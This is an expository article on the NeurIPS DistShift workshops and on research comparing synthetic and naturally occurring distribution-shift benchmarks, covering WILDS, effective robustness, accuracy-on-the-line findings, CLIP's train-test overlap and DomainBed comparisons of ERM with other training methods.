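# The DistShift workshops' research agenda: naturally occurring distribution shifts versus synthetic robustness benchmarks

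## What the DistShift workshops were and what they asked for

Distribution shift is a difference between a machine-learning model's training data and the data on which people later test or use it. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, hosted a one-day Workshop on Distribution Shifts (DistShift) in 2021, 2022 and 2023, each time in December. The organizers wanted more research on the shifts that arise when people deploy a model, for example at a new hospital or on pictures from a new camera. Much of the earlier research had relied on artificially corrupted images and on test sets that researchers had built to study shift.

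Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers to decide whether a small patch of a lymph-node slide contains tumour tissue. The patches came from one of the ten datasets in *WILDS*, their benchmark of real-world shifts. The classifiers were right 93.2% of the time on new patches from the hospitals that supplied the training data, but 70.3% of the time on patches from another hospital. Half of the patches contain tumour, so guessing would score 50%, and at the other hospital the classifiers lost more than half of their advantage over guessing. Hospitals differ in their patients and in how they stain and scan slides. Earlier work on similar data suggests that staining is the main cause of the drop.

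Each hospital in this example is a domain, meaning a source of data with its own distribution. The 93.2% is in-distribution (ID) performance, and the 70.3% is out-of-distribution (OOD) performance. The two figures come from different slides, though, and the new hospital's slides may be harder to read. Koh and colleagues illustrate this problem with models that detect wheat heads in photographs. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and crowded heads are harder to pick out, so a model could score lower there even if all its training data came from those regions. A fairer comparison uses the same test data for two models, one trained only on the old domains and the other on a mixture that includes the new domain. This requires labelled data from the new domain, which are often scarce.

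The classifiers came from ordinary training, which the field calls empirical risk minimization (ERM). It picks the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input such as a slide patch, $y_i$ is its correct label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the model's prediction, and the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The formula has no term for the domain, so a patch counts the same whichever hospital it came from.

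### Domain generalization and subpopulation shift

Koh and colleagues describe training and test data as two mixtures of the same ingredients. Write $P_d$ for the distribution of data in domain $d$. Then

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

where the weights $q_d$ are each domain's share of the data and add up to one. The domains themselves stay as they are, and a shift is a change in the weights. With plenty of data, the quantity that ERM minimizes is therefore close to $\sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} L_d(\theta)$, with $L_d$ the average loss in domain $d$. A domain with a small weight hardly affects this sum, and a domain with zero weight drops out of it.

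In domain generalization, the training and test domains don't overlap, so the test domains have zero weight in training, as with the tumour detector. Researchers usually judge a model by its average error on the new domains. The training objective contains no information about those domains, so a model can succeed only if they resemble the old ones in some way. Benchmark builders therefore test on another hospital or another wildlife camera, and nobody expects a model to cope with an arbitrary change.

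In subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in the training data, and only the proportions change. For example, if group A supplies 95% of the data and group B supplies 5%, a model that is right on 95% of A's examples and 55% of B's has an average accuracy of 93%. Swapping the proportions lowers the average to 57%. Researchers usually score such a model on its worst group, here 55%, which is the lowest average accuracy that any mixture of the groups can produce. Group DRO, a training method, tries to raise this figure by minimizing the worst-off group's loss. One of the WILDS datasets has this kind of shift. A classifier must sort online comments into toxic and harmless, and the groups are comments that mention particular demographic identities, including Black, Muslim and female.

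Some applications mix the two problems. A model that classifies land use from satellite images may train on images from before 2013 and then be used on images from 2016 onwards. The years are new, but the world regions are the same, and Africa has far fewer training images than the Americas. The notation also treats each $P_d$ as fixed, so reweighting the old domains cannot describe cases where people act on a model's outputs and change the data it later receives.

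### Synthetic, constructed and in-the-wild shifts

The same algebra applies wherever the domains come from. For the DistShift organizers the origin mattered a good deal.

Researchers make a synthetic shift by altering existing examples. ImageNet-C adds noise and other corruptions to photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. Colored MNIST changes the colours of handwritten digits. In a constructed split, researchers leave the pictures unaltered but train a model on one kind and test it on another. With PACS, for example, they can train on cartoons and other stylized images and test on photographs. DomainNet allows similar pairings among photographs, sketches, clip art and paintings.

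An in-the-wild shift arises in an actual application. Researchers still make the split themselves, by deciding which hospitals go into the test set, but it imitates a shift that deployment would cause anyway. A company that sells a tumour detector, for example, will sell it to hospitals that contributed no slides. Koh and colleagues therefore chose their splits together with specialists in each application.

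Researchers use "natural" to mean either that nobody has altered the data or that the shift is likely to occur in deployment. A shift from photographs to sketches is natural only in the first sense, since few people will train a product on photographs and then use it on sketches. The DistShift organizers used the second sense when they wrote of shifts that "arise naturally in real-world application contexts".

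A realistic shift may also be harmless. Koh and colleagues included a dataset in their benchmark only if its shift caused a large drop in performance. They left out several real shifts that did not, including one across locations in driving footage and one across product categories in Amazon reviews. Their benchmark therefore provides little evidence about how often a change of location or customer hurts performance in general.

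### The three editions and their calls

| Edition | Date and place | Subtitle | Organizers | WILDS authors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 13 December, online | Connecting Methods and Applications | 9 | Sagawa, Koh, Liang, Levine |
| 2022 | 3 December, New Orleans | Connecting Methods and Applications | 10 | Sagawa, Koh, Finn |
| 2023 | 15 December, New Orleans | New Frontiers with Foundation Models | 9 | Sagawa, Koh |

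Some of the same people worked on the workshops and the WILDS benchmark. Shiori Sagawa and Pang Wei Koh, the joint first authors of WILDS, helped organize all three editions, as did Fanny Yang of ETH Zurich and Hongseok Namkoong of Columbia University. The e-mailed call for NeurIPS (2021) also lists the WILDS authors Percy Liang and Sergey Levine, and the one for NeurIPS (2022) lists another, Chelsea Finn. The number of WILDS authors among the organizers fell from four to two, so the workshop should not be treated as part of the benchmark project, but their common outlook is clear.

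The organizers listed four areas of interest on the website for the first edition, *Connecting Methods and Applications* (2021). They kept the same wording on the website for the NeurIPS 2022 edition, which accepted 96 papers.

The organizers wanted examples of shifts from real applications, especially from fields that machine-learning researchers seldom discuss, such as education, sustainable development and conservation. A paper could simply describe a shift and its effects, and the organizers stressed that it did not need a new algorithm. The choice of speakers fits this interest in other fields. In 2022 they included a sociolinguist, a political scientist who works on carrying experimental results over to new populations, and the director of an institute for biogeochemistry.

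The organizers invited many kinds of new methods, from causal inference to the active collection of better data, and encouraged authors to evaluate them on real-world shifts. They also sought ways to characterize shifts, in experiments or in theory, and asked which theoretical settings capture useful aspects of real-world shifts.

The organizers wrote that subpopulation shifts were underrepresented in the benchmarks of the time. This was true of WILDS itself, where only one of the ten datasets is purely a subpopulation problem, five are domain generalization problems, and four are hybrids. The organizers also asked for evaluations without fixed training and test sets, because some applications involve a stream of changing data or a feedback loop between model and data. One of the six spotlight talks in 2022 presented work by Rohan Taori and Tatsunori Hashimoto on how models amplify dataset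 biases through such feedback loops.

The organizers made their argument against synthetic benchmarks in their research papers. In these calls, they did not reject such benchmarks or claim that progress on them fails to carry over to real shifts. Koh and colleagues claim that recoloured digits and cartoon-to-photo tests do not generally resemble the shifts that occur in deployment. They also claim that a model's robustness to one shift "need not transfer" to another. The argument depends mostly on this second claim, because if robustness did carry over reliably, an unrealistic benchmark could substitute for a realistic one and would be easier to build.

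They cite earlier comparisons in which models withstood image corruptions but still did poorly on images from other datasets. They also cite a method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset but consistently harmed it on satellite images. These examples show that robustness need not transfer, but not how often it fails to. The same paper also contains a case where transfer worked, in which training on artificially blurred pictures improved performance on naturally blurry ones.

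The paper also calls synthetic datasets useful and important for developing methods, because a shift that changes one thing at a time allows a controlled experiment. If only the background of a picture changes, a drop in accuracy must come from the background. A new hospital brings new patients, stains and scanners at once, so the cause of a drop is harder to isolate. Sagawa was the lead author of the work that introduced Waterbirds, a synthetic dataset with altered backgrounds. The paper argues that the field needed both kinds of test and had too few realistic ones.

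### The turn to foundation models in 2023

The organizers narrowed the theme of the third edition to foundation models, large models pretrained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. They explained on the website for NeurIPS (2023) that foundation models fine-tuned, or further trained, on a specific task held the best results on several WILDS datasets, but that substantial gaps remained between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance. They grouped the open problems under four headings.

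- **Empirical trends.** Which features of foundation models produce the added robustness, for instance their size or the diversity of their pretraining data? On which shifts does the gain hold, and are there shifts on which larger models do worse?
- **Pretraining.** The broad data seldom resemble the data of the final task, and in specialized areas such as medical text the mismatch is drastic. How much does this hurt, and what can developers do about it during pretraining?
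- **Adaptation.** Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can remove part of the robustness that pretraining had provided. Why does this happen, and how can developers adapt a model without the loss?
- **Generation.** Most research had dealt with models that classify or predict. What does a shift do to a model that writes text or makes images, for example when a prompt is of a type that was rare in training? Could generated data in turn help to make classifiers more robust?

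Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's ratings to steer a chatbot towards helpful and harmless answers. The organizers described even this method as an attempt to deal with the distribution shift between internet text and the chatbot's intended use.

This was a larger change than the new subtitle suggests, because it is often hard to establish whether a test domain was absent from the training data of a model pretrained on a vast scrape of the internet. In the earlier framework, the training domains are known, and a test hospital is new because the researchers kept it out of the training data. A 2023 spotlight paper examined whether CLIP, a model that learned from images paired with captions, generalizes well mainly because its training images resemble the test images. In the e-mailed call for NeurIPS (2023), the organizers still welcomed studies of distribution shift that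 did not involve foundation models.

### After 2023

There is no sign of a fourth edition. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops* (Salim, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives a preliminary programme of 56 workshops, including one on fine-tuning but none on distribution shifts by name. Masashi Sugiyama, who helped to organize DistShift in 2022 and 2023, gave a talk that November on the field's recent history, *Machine Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Sugiyama, 2024). One slide grouped the "Distribution Shift" and "Finetuning" workshops held at NeurIPS from 2021 to 2024. The grouping hints at continuity between the two, but it is not an explicit statement that one succeeded the other.

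No San Diego workshop at NeurIPS in 2025 used the DistShift name. The closest match was "Reliable ML from Unreliable Data", which covered distribution shift, deliberate attacks and users who game algorithms. None of its four organizers had organized DistShift. NeurIPS also had a site in Mexico City that year, so the San Diego list alone does not show whether DistShift met in 2025. The preliminary list of 102 workshops from NeurIPS (2026), due to meet from 11 to 13 December, also has none under that name.

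Research on the subject has continued at other conferences. A workshop at ICLR (2026) on monitoring and robustness under distribution shift received 126 submissions. The *Call for Papers* (2026) for a CVPR workshop on domain generalization described much of the research as still limited to "relatively simple scenarios", often with a single task, a single type of data and a straightforward shift.

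## Does robustness to synthetic corruptions predict robustness to natural shifts?

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested whether existing models that cope with artificial noise and blur also cope with new, unaltered photographs. They evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. The classifiers included 78 with standard training, 30 trained on much more data, and 86 that developers had tried to make robust, for instance by training on distorted images.

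The synthetic conditions include 38 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and simulated fog. They also include adversarial attacks, which are tiny pixel changes that an algorithm picks to make a given model fail. For natural shifts, Taori and colleagues used test sets of unaltered images. ImageNetV2 is a second ImageNet test set, built by closely repeating the original collection procedure. People do about equally well on both sets, so a model's lower accuracy on the new one is hard to justify. ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes, and two further sets consist of video frames. None of these sets reproduces the conditions of a particular deployment.

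### Separating robustness from accuracy

Suppose a shift lowers one model's accuracy from 80% to 75% and another's from 90% to 76%. The second model is still more accurate under the shift, but it lost 14 points while the first lost 5. Taori and colleagues would call the first model more robust. Ranking the models by shifted accuracy alone would reverse that order, because shifted accuracy also depends on general skill at the task.

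They therefore compared each model with standard models of the same ordinary accuracy. Among the standard models, ImageNet accuracy predicts ImageNetV2 accuracy almost perfectly ($r^2$ rounds to 1.00), and the fit for ObjectNet is nearly as good (0.95). The relationship is a straight line once both accuracies are on a logit scale, where $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This line gives a baseline $\beta(x)$, the shifted accuracy to expect from a standard model whose ordinary accuracy is $x$. Effective robustness is the distance above the baseline:

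$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the ordinary test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy under the shift. If standard models with 80% accuracy on the ordinary test set typically fell to 68% under the shift, and those with 90% fell to 81%, the first model in the example would have an effective robustness of +7 points and the second −5 points.

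A model can sit above the baseline and still be a poor choice, because a treatment may lower both accuracies. Taori and colleagues therefore also measured relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when a treatment turns model $f$ into model $f'$:

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

Adversarial training, in which a model is trained on inputs altered to fool it, shows why effective and relative robustness both matter. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, a video test, a model gets credit for a frame only if it also classifies the near-identical neighbouring frames correctly. Adversarially trained variants of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, averaged +4.3 points of effective robustness on this test but −8.5 points of relative robustness, so the ordinary ResNet-50 still got more frames right. On YTBB-Robust, the other video set, the averages were +3.9 and −0.7.

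### Correlations between synthetic and natural robustness

Taori and colleagues then excluded the standard models and compared the rest on synthetic and natural robustness. A correlation of 1 would mean the synthetic measure perfectly predicts effective robustness on the natural set, and 0 would mean the two have no linear relation.

| Natural test set | Correlation with average over corruptions | Correlation with average over adversarial attacks |
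|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet-R (artworks, toys and other renditions) | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The correlation of 0.24 means that corruption robustness accounts for about 6% of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2. That variation is small, since almost all the models lie within about two points of the baseline. Sampling noise makes up a larger share of such small differences and can lower the correlation. But the small spread also shows that methods that had brought large gains on corrupted images hardly moved any model off the ImageNetV2 baseline. The video frames are a partial exception, and Taori and colleagues describe those correlations as significant but not very strong.

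Training on much more data was the only treatment that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. The best cited case on ImageNetV2 was a model trained on 300 million extra images. Its accuracy dropped 7.5 points, compared with the 8.6 points the baseline predicted. Another model trained on the same 300 million images did slightly worse than the baseline predicted.

To test the effect of quantity directly, they trained new models on between a half and one thirty-second of the ImageNet images, and others on 500, 250 or 125 of its 1,000 classes. The models trained on less data were less accurate, but they stayed on the same baseline, so their effective robustness did not change. More data of the same kind does not seem to add robustness, at least up to the size of ImageNet. The larger collections may have helped because they are more varied, or because the benefit only begins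 at larger sizes.

### Individual corruptions and the question of cause

A few individual corruptions predict natural robustness better than an average over dozens of them. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to changed brightness had a correlation of 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and 0.48 on ObjectNet. Blur and colour saturation also did better than the average. No single corruption predicted robustness on all the natural sets, and the correlations are sensitive to how the images are processed. The 0.56 for brightness comes from the published image files, which use JPEG compression, and it falls to 0.34 when the researchers apply the corruption without saving the images to disk.

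Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, tried to choose corruptions more systematically. They started with 40 and counted two as overlapping if training on one made a model robust to the other. They grouped corruptions with similar overlaps into six categories, including blurs, lighting changes and colour distortions. From these categories they assembled thousands of small benchmarks. For each, they computed how closely 21 models' accuracy drops on it matched their drops on five natural test sets.

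Synthetic corruptions predicted robustness to natural shifts better when they were more varied. With six corruptions, the average correlation was 0.67 when they came from two groups and 0.72 when they came from all six groups. With three corruptions from each group, it rose to 0.75, compared with about 0.70 or less for two existing benchmarks, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P. But on ImageNetV2 the existing benchmarks had higher correlations, about 0.86 or more compared with 0.79.

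These correlations are much higher than those of Taori and colleagues, but the two sets aren't directly comparable, because Laugros and colleagues used the raw drop in accuracy, with no baseline to remove the effect of ordinary accuracy. They report checking that the models' ordinary accuracies were comparable, but their set includes ResNet-18 and a large network pretrained on Instagram photos, for which Taori and colleagues list ImageNet accuracies of 69.8% and 84.2%. More accurate models tend to lose less accuracy under many kinds of shift, which would produce a correlation even if no model had any special robustness. Comparing the correlations across benchmarks is more informative than their absolute values, because every benchmark was tested with the same models.

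Even a high correlation between corruption robustness and effective robustness would not show what causes it. Ready-made models differ in architecture, data and training, and any of these can affect both scores. The correlation also depends on which models are available. On ImageNet-R, the correlation with corruption robustness is 0.35 across all the non-standard models, but 0.76 among those with a robustness treatment other than adversarial training.

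Changing one thing in training and measuring the result gives stronger evidence. Taori and colleagues tested a model trained on images with altered colour saturation. Under that corruption it lost 1 point, while an ordinary model lost 12, but on video it lost 18 points and the ordinary model lost 19. Similarly, a ResNet-50 trained with altered brightness scored 0.3 points below the ImageNetV2 baseline, about the same as an ordinary ResNet-50. Brightness robustness may therefore help to identify models that will do well on ImageNetV2, but training for it did not improve the model's result relative to the baseline.

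### Where training on distorted images helped

Some training experiments did show transfer. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) introduced DeepAugment, which passes each training image through a second neural network that outputs images, while randomly disturbing that network's weights and internal signals. This produces recognizable but distorted pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues combined DeepAugment with AugMix, an earlier method that mixes simple edits such as shifting an image or reducing its number of colours.

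They also built ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 63.9% of them, and training with both methods cut this to 53.2%. Error on ordinary photographs of the same classes barely changed (from 7.9% to 8.0%), so the improvement did not come from better general accuracy. When Taori and colleagues added these models to their collection, they measured effective robustness on ImageNet-R of 10.2 points for the ResNet-50 and 11.2 for a larger network. The models had no such advantage on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

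Hendrycks and colleagues also collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs. Every type of treatment that helped on ImageNet-C's synthetic corruptions also helped on these photographs. They called their findings a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks.

Their other results do not support such a general claim. In one task, a model trained on 2019 photographs from the United States, Canada and Mexico classifies shopfronts by type of business. Its error of 27.2% rose by less than two points on photographs from an older camera or an earlier year, but reached 56.7% on photographs from France. DeepAugment raised the French error slightly, to 59.1%, and AugMix lowered it slightly, to 55.4%. On clothing photographs with changes in size, viewpoint and zoom, no method performed much better than its accuracy on unshifted photographs would predict.

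Hendrycks and colleagues explain the pattern by texture. Standard classifiers rely heavily on surface texture, and training on distorted images reduces this reliance. This helps when a shift changes texture, as blur and embroidery do. French shopfronts differ in architecture and design, which the distortions do not imitate. The explanation fits the results and implies that transfer depends on how well the distortion matches the shift. Of these tests, the shopfront task is the closest to what the DistShift organizers wanted, since a company could well use such a classifier in a new country. ImageNet-R is closer to a constructed split, because models are trained on photographs and tested mostly on art and toys.

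### The line between ID and OOD accuracy

Effective robustness depends on a regular baseline, so it matters how often one exists. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted their OOD accuracy against their ID accuracy. On many shifts the points lay close to a straight line after a rescaling much like the logit. The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.997 for a re-collected set of small everyday images and 0.984 for WILDS satellite images from later years. Neural networks, nearest-neighbour methods and other older techniques all fell on the same line. Training a model longer or on more data of the same kind changed its position along the line but did not move it off the line.

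They offer a simple model of how this can happen. There are two classes, and the inputs form two round Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions, centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with spread $\sigma$. The shift multiplies the centres by $\alpha$ and the spread by $\gamma$. It also pushes the two centres a distance $c$ in opposite directions along a random line, whose direction is the unit vector $\Delta$. For a linear classifier with weights $\theta$, write $\Phi^{-1}$ for the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. Then

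$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}) + \frac{c}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top \Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

The first term is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, the same for every classifier. The second depends on how closely the classifier's weights align with the random push. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so this term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. If $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 1$, a classifier with 95% ID accuracy will have about 87.5% accuracy under the shift, and one with 85% will have about 77%, regardless of how they were trained.

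The argument fails if the classifier's weights are related to the direction of the shift. Pretraining on other data can create such a relationship and lift a model above the line. The pattern can also break if an adversary picks the shift after seeing the models, or if the shift changes the shape of the clouds. For small images with ordinary Gaussian noise, $R^2$ was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

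The tumour-detection data from WILDS are the most striking exception to the linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Without a linear trend there is no useful baseline $\beta$, so effective robustness is not a meaningful measure for this shift.

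In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy data together with nuisance features, which carry no real information about the label, can even make ID and OOD accuracy negatively correlated. They also proved a lower bound on the OOD error of linear classifiers under these conditions. Spurious features, or shortcuts, can have the same effect. For example, if the training hospitals happen to scan most of their tumour slides on one machine, a model that recognizes the machine will do better at those hospitals and worse elsewhere.

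When OOD accuracy rises reliably with ID accuracy on a benchmark, shortcuts that help in one place and hurt in another probably play little part in the benchmark's shift. Such a benchmark may represent some deployments fairly, but it is a poor test of methods meant to stop models from using shortcuts, so ordinary training will look hard to beat on it.

### Models trained on web images

CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images, did far better on several of these natural test sets than the ImageNet baseline would predict, but it may have seen similar images in training. The same problem had already come up with models pretrained on a billion Instagram images. That pretraining cut one network's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues doubted whether this counted as robustness to a shift, because Instagram contains plenty of art and the model may have seen similar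 pictures.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested this explanation by retraining CLIP. They used LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, and ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings of ImageNet objects. About 3.1% of the test sketches had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in the ImageNet training set. Similarity clearly affected CLIP's accuracy, which was 35% on sketches that nothing in LAION-400M closely resembled and up to 69% on sketches with a copy in LAION-400M.

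They then took a version of LAION with about 200 million images, added ImageNet, and removed the 8.3 million images that were closer to a test sketch than any ImageNet image was. A CLIP model trained on the remainder scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same ordinary accuracy would score roughly 14%. Close matches therefore explain about 5 points of CLIP's advantage, leaving about 30 unexplained.

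The experiment deliberately changes the training data, so it supports a causal conclusion that comparing existing models could not, though a narrow one. The remaining data still contained many sketches, and CLIP may have combined sketches of cats with photographs of dogs to recognize sketches of dogs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not try to remove all sketches, because they saw no clear way to decide whether, for instance, a tattoo or a small drawing on a mug counts as one. They therefore make no claim about how CLIP would do on a style it had never seen. They credit the scale and diversity of the data for the remaining advantage, but did not test these separately. Alex Fang and colleagues had earlier compared the training data with other possible causes, such as learning from captions, and also found that the data played a key part.

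Synthetic tests have the same problem, because the web is full of blurry, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer out of distribution for web-trained models. They easily found similar images in LAION. They also compared LAION with ImageNet-C using a CLIP model's features and a standard distance score, which came to about 40 (higher means less similar). They cite the CLIP experiment and a 2024 follow-up by Mayilvahanan and others as evidence that test sets defined by style, such as sketches, also overlap with LAION.

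As a replacement, they made six distortions that are unlikely to occur online. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. The distance from LAION rose to about 70. Scores on ImageNet-C had levelled off among the 58 vision models they tested, but the same models differed widely on the new images. In 2025, the best models already matched or outperformed the best of 19 human participants on these images.

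Li and colleagues thus made their test more artificial in order to make it novel, while the DistShift organizers had asked for tests closer to real use. If a model has already seen a lot of blur, a high score on bent lines is better evidence that it generalizes to unfamiliar images than a high score on blur. But greater distance from the training data does not show whether the score predicts accuracy at a new hospital or in a new country.

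## Training experiments: standard training against methods built for new domains

To compare how well training methods work on a new domain, researchers train copies of the same starting network on the same data, using a different method for each. Comparing ready-made models cannot show which method works best. The usual baseline is standard training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), and each of the other methods adds something intended to improve performance on unseen domains.

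CORAL adds a penalty when a network represents different domains differently. It compares the network's features, the internal values from which the last layer computes a prediction. For two domains whose features have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $C_1$ and $C_2$, the training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{ERM}} + \lambda\left(\lVert \mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \lVert C_1-C_2\rVert_F^2\right)$$

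Researchers choose the penalty weight $\lambda$ before training. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) aims to learn features for which the same linear classifier is optimal in every training domain. FixMatch uses unlabelled images as well as labelled ones. The network labels a lightly altered copy of an unlabelled image and, if it is confident, trains to give the same label to a heavily distorted copy.

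### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argued that published results were hard to compare because researchers had used different networks, datasets and tuning procedures. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a testbed with seven image datasets. Two contain handwritten digits with altered colours or rotations, and four, including PACS and DomainNet, are constructed splits. Only Terra Incognita, which has wildlife photographs from cameras in different places, resembles a shift in deployment. They held out each domain in turn, training on the others and testing on it. They tried 20 random settings of the hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, for each method, and ran the whole study three times.

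They then compared three model selection rules for choosing one of the 20 settings. Training-domain validation picks the model with the best accuracy on held-back images from the training domains. Leave-one-domain-out validation leaves out each training domain in turn and picks the settings that do best on the omitted domains. Test-domain validation uses labelled images from the hidden domain. Nobody has such images in a true domain generalization problem, so this rule only indicates what better selection might achieve.

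In the published version, which kept the title, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) tested more methods and reran the experiments, so the figures differ slightly.

| | First version (2020) | Published version (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Methods, including ERM | 9 | 14 |
| Networks trained | 45,900 | 58,000 |
| Average accuracy, training-domain validation: ERM | 67.0% | 66.6% |
| Average accuracy, training-domain validation: best rival (CORAL) | 67.2% | 67.5% |
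| Colored MNIST, test-domain validation: ERM | 58.5% | 57.8% |
| Colored MNIST, test-domain validation: IRM | 70.2% | 67.7% |

No other method's lead over ERM in the published version was statistically significant. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also state that no method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any selection rule, but in their results CORAL beat it by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out validation (65.0% against 63.2%). The largest part of that lead comes from Terra Incognita (46.3% against 41.4%), where scores varied considerably between the three runs.

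On Colored MNIST, the relationship between a digit's colour and its label changes from domain to domain. IRM is meant for this kind of problem, and in the published version it beat ERM by about 10 points with test-domain validation. With training-domain validation, its lead shrank to half a point (52.0% against 51.5%), probably because models that rely on colour score well on held-back training images. IRM could produce better models, but the researchers had no legitimate way to identify them. On all six other datasets, IRM scored below ERM even with test-domain validation.

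ERM did well partly because of the network. Moving from ResNet-18 to the larger ResNet-50 raised its average accuracy from 62.8% to 66.6%. That average includes two datasets of digits that use neither network. On the other five, the gain was about 5 points, far more than any rival method added. Many earlier papers had used the smaller network, so some of the progress they reported may have come from comparing a new method with a weak baseline.

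Matching ERM is only weak evidence that a method helps. CORAL with its penalty weight $\lambda$ set to 0 is the same as ERM, and most of the other methods have similar settings, so careful tuning can bring them up to ERM's level even if what they add is useless. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also doubted that their datasets were the right ones, since anyone who wants to classify cartoons can label a few. They suggested more realistic tasks, such as medical imaging in different hospitals.

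### WILDS

Koh and colleagues supplied tasks of this kind. They required realistic shifts, large drops in performance, and training data from several domains, with each example's domain recorded, so that a method could learn from the differences between domains.

Koh and colleagues' work with records of New York police stops shows why researchers should measure in-distribution (ID) performance on the test distribution. The task was to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. Models did much worse for some racial groups and locations, but a distribution shift probably wasn't the cause, because models trained specifically on those groups or locations did no better. The data for them were probably noisier, and Koh and colleagues left the dataset out of their benchmark.

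Where Koh and colleagues had enough labelled data from the new domains, they compared the ordinary model with one trained on a mixture of old and new domains. On satellite images (FMoW), accuracy in the worst region was 48.6% for the mixed model and 32.3% for the ordinary one. On microscope images of cells (RxRx1), accuracy was 39.8% for the mixed model and 29.9% for the ordinary one. These gaps are good evidence that the shift itself lowers accuracy.

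Two of the best-known drops come from the weaker comparison, which measures ID performance on held-out data from the training domains. On iWildCam, where models identify animals in camera-trap photographs, ERM's macro F1, which counts rare and common species equally, fell from 47.0 to 31.0. This comparison is fairly reliable because the researchers divided 323 cameras at random, so the test cameras should be about as hard as the others. The Camelyon17 tumour data comes from only five hospitals, so harder test slides could explain part of its 23-point drop.

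The next table compares the methods on new domains. Four of the datasets also involve subpopulation shift. Higher scores are better, but the measures differ between rows.

| Dataset | What changes | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Camera | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | Laboratory batch | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
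| OGB-MolPCBA | Core structure of a molecule | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat | Place and time | 51.2 | – | – | 47.9 |
| FMoW | Year and region | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | Country | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon | Reviewer | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150 | Code repository | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

ERM had the best average score on eight of the nine datasets, though some of its leads are within the variation between runs. CORAL's lead on iWildCam was small. The other methods clearly did better than ERM only on the online comments, a pure subpopulation problem. Koh and colleagues point out that the tests were partly outside the settings these methods were meant for, since CORAL's inventors designed it for cases with unlabelled data from the new domain, and group DRO is a method for subpopulation shift. So the results are stronger evidence against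 using these methods as general remedies than against the ideas behind them.

Koh and colleagues left out of WILDS shifts that caused only modest drops in performance, such as several in Amazon and Yelp reviews, so the benchmark exaggerates how often standard training (ERM) fails. This selection shouldn't favour ERM over rival methods, though, because a large drop leaves those methods more room to improve on ERM.

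### The same methods on sketches and on tumour slides

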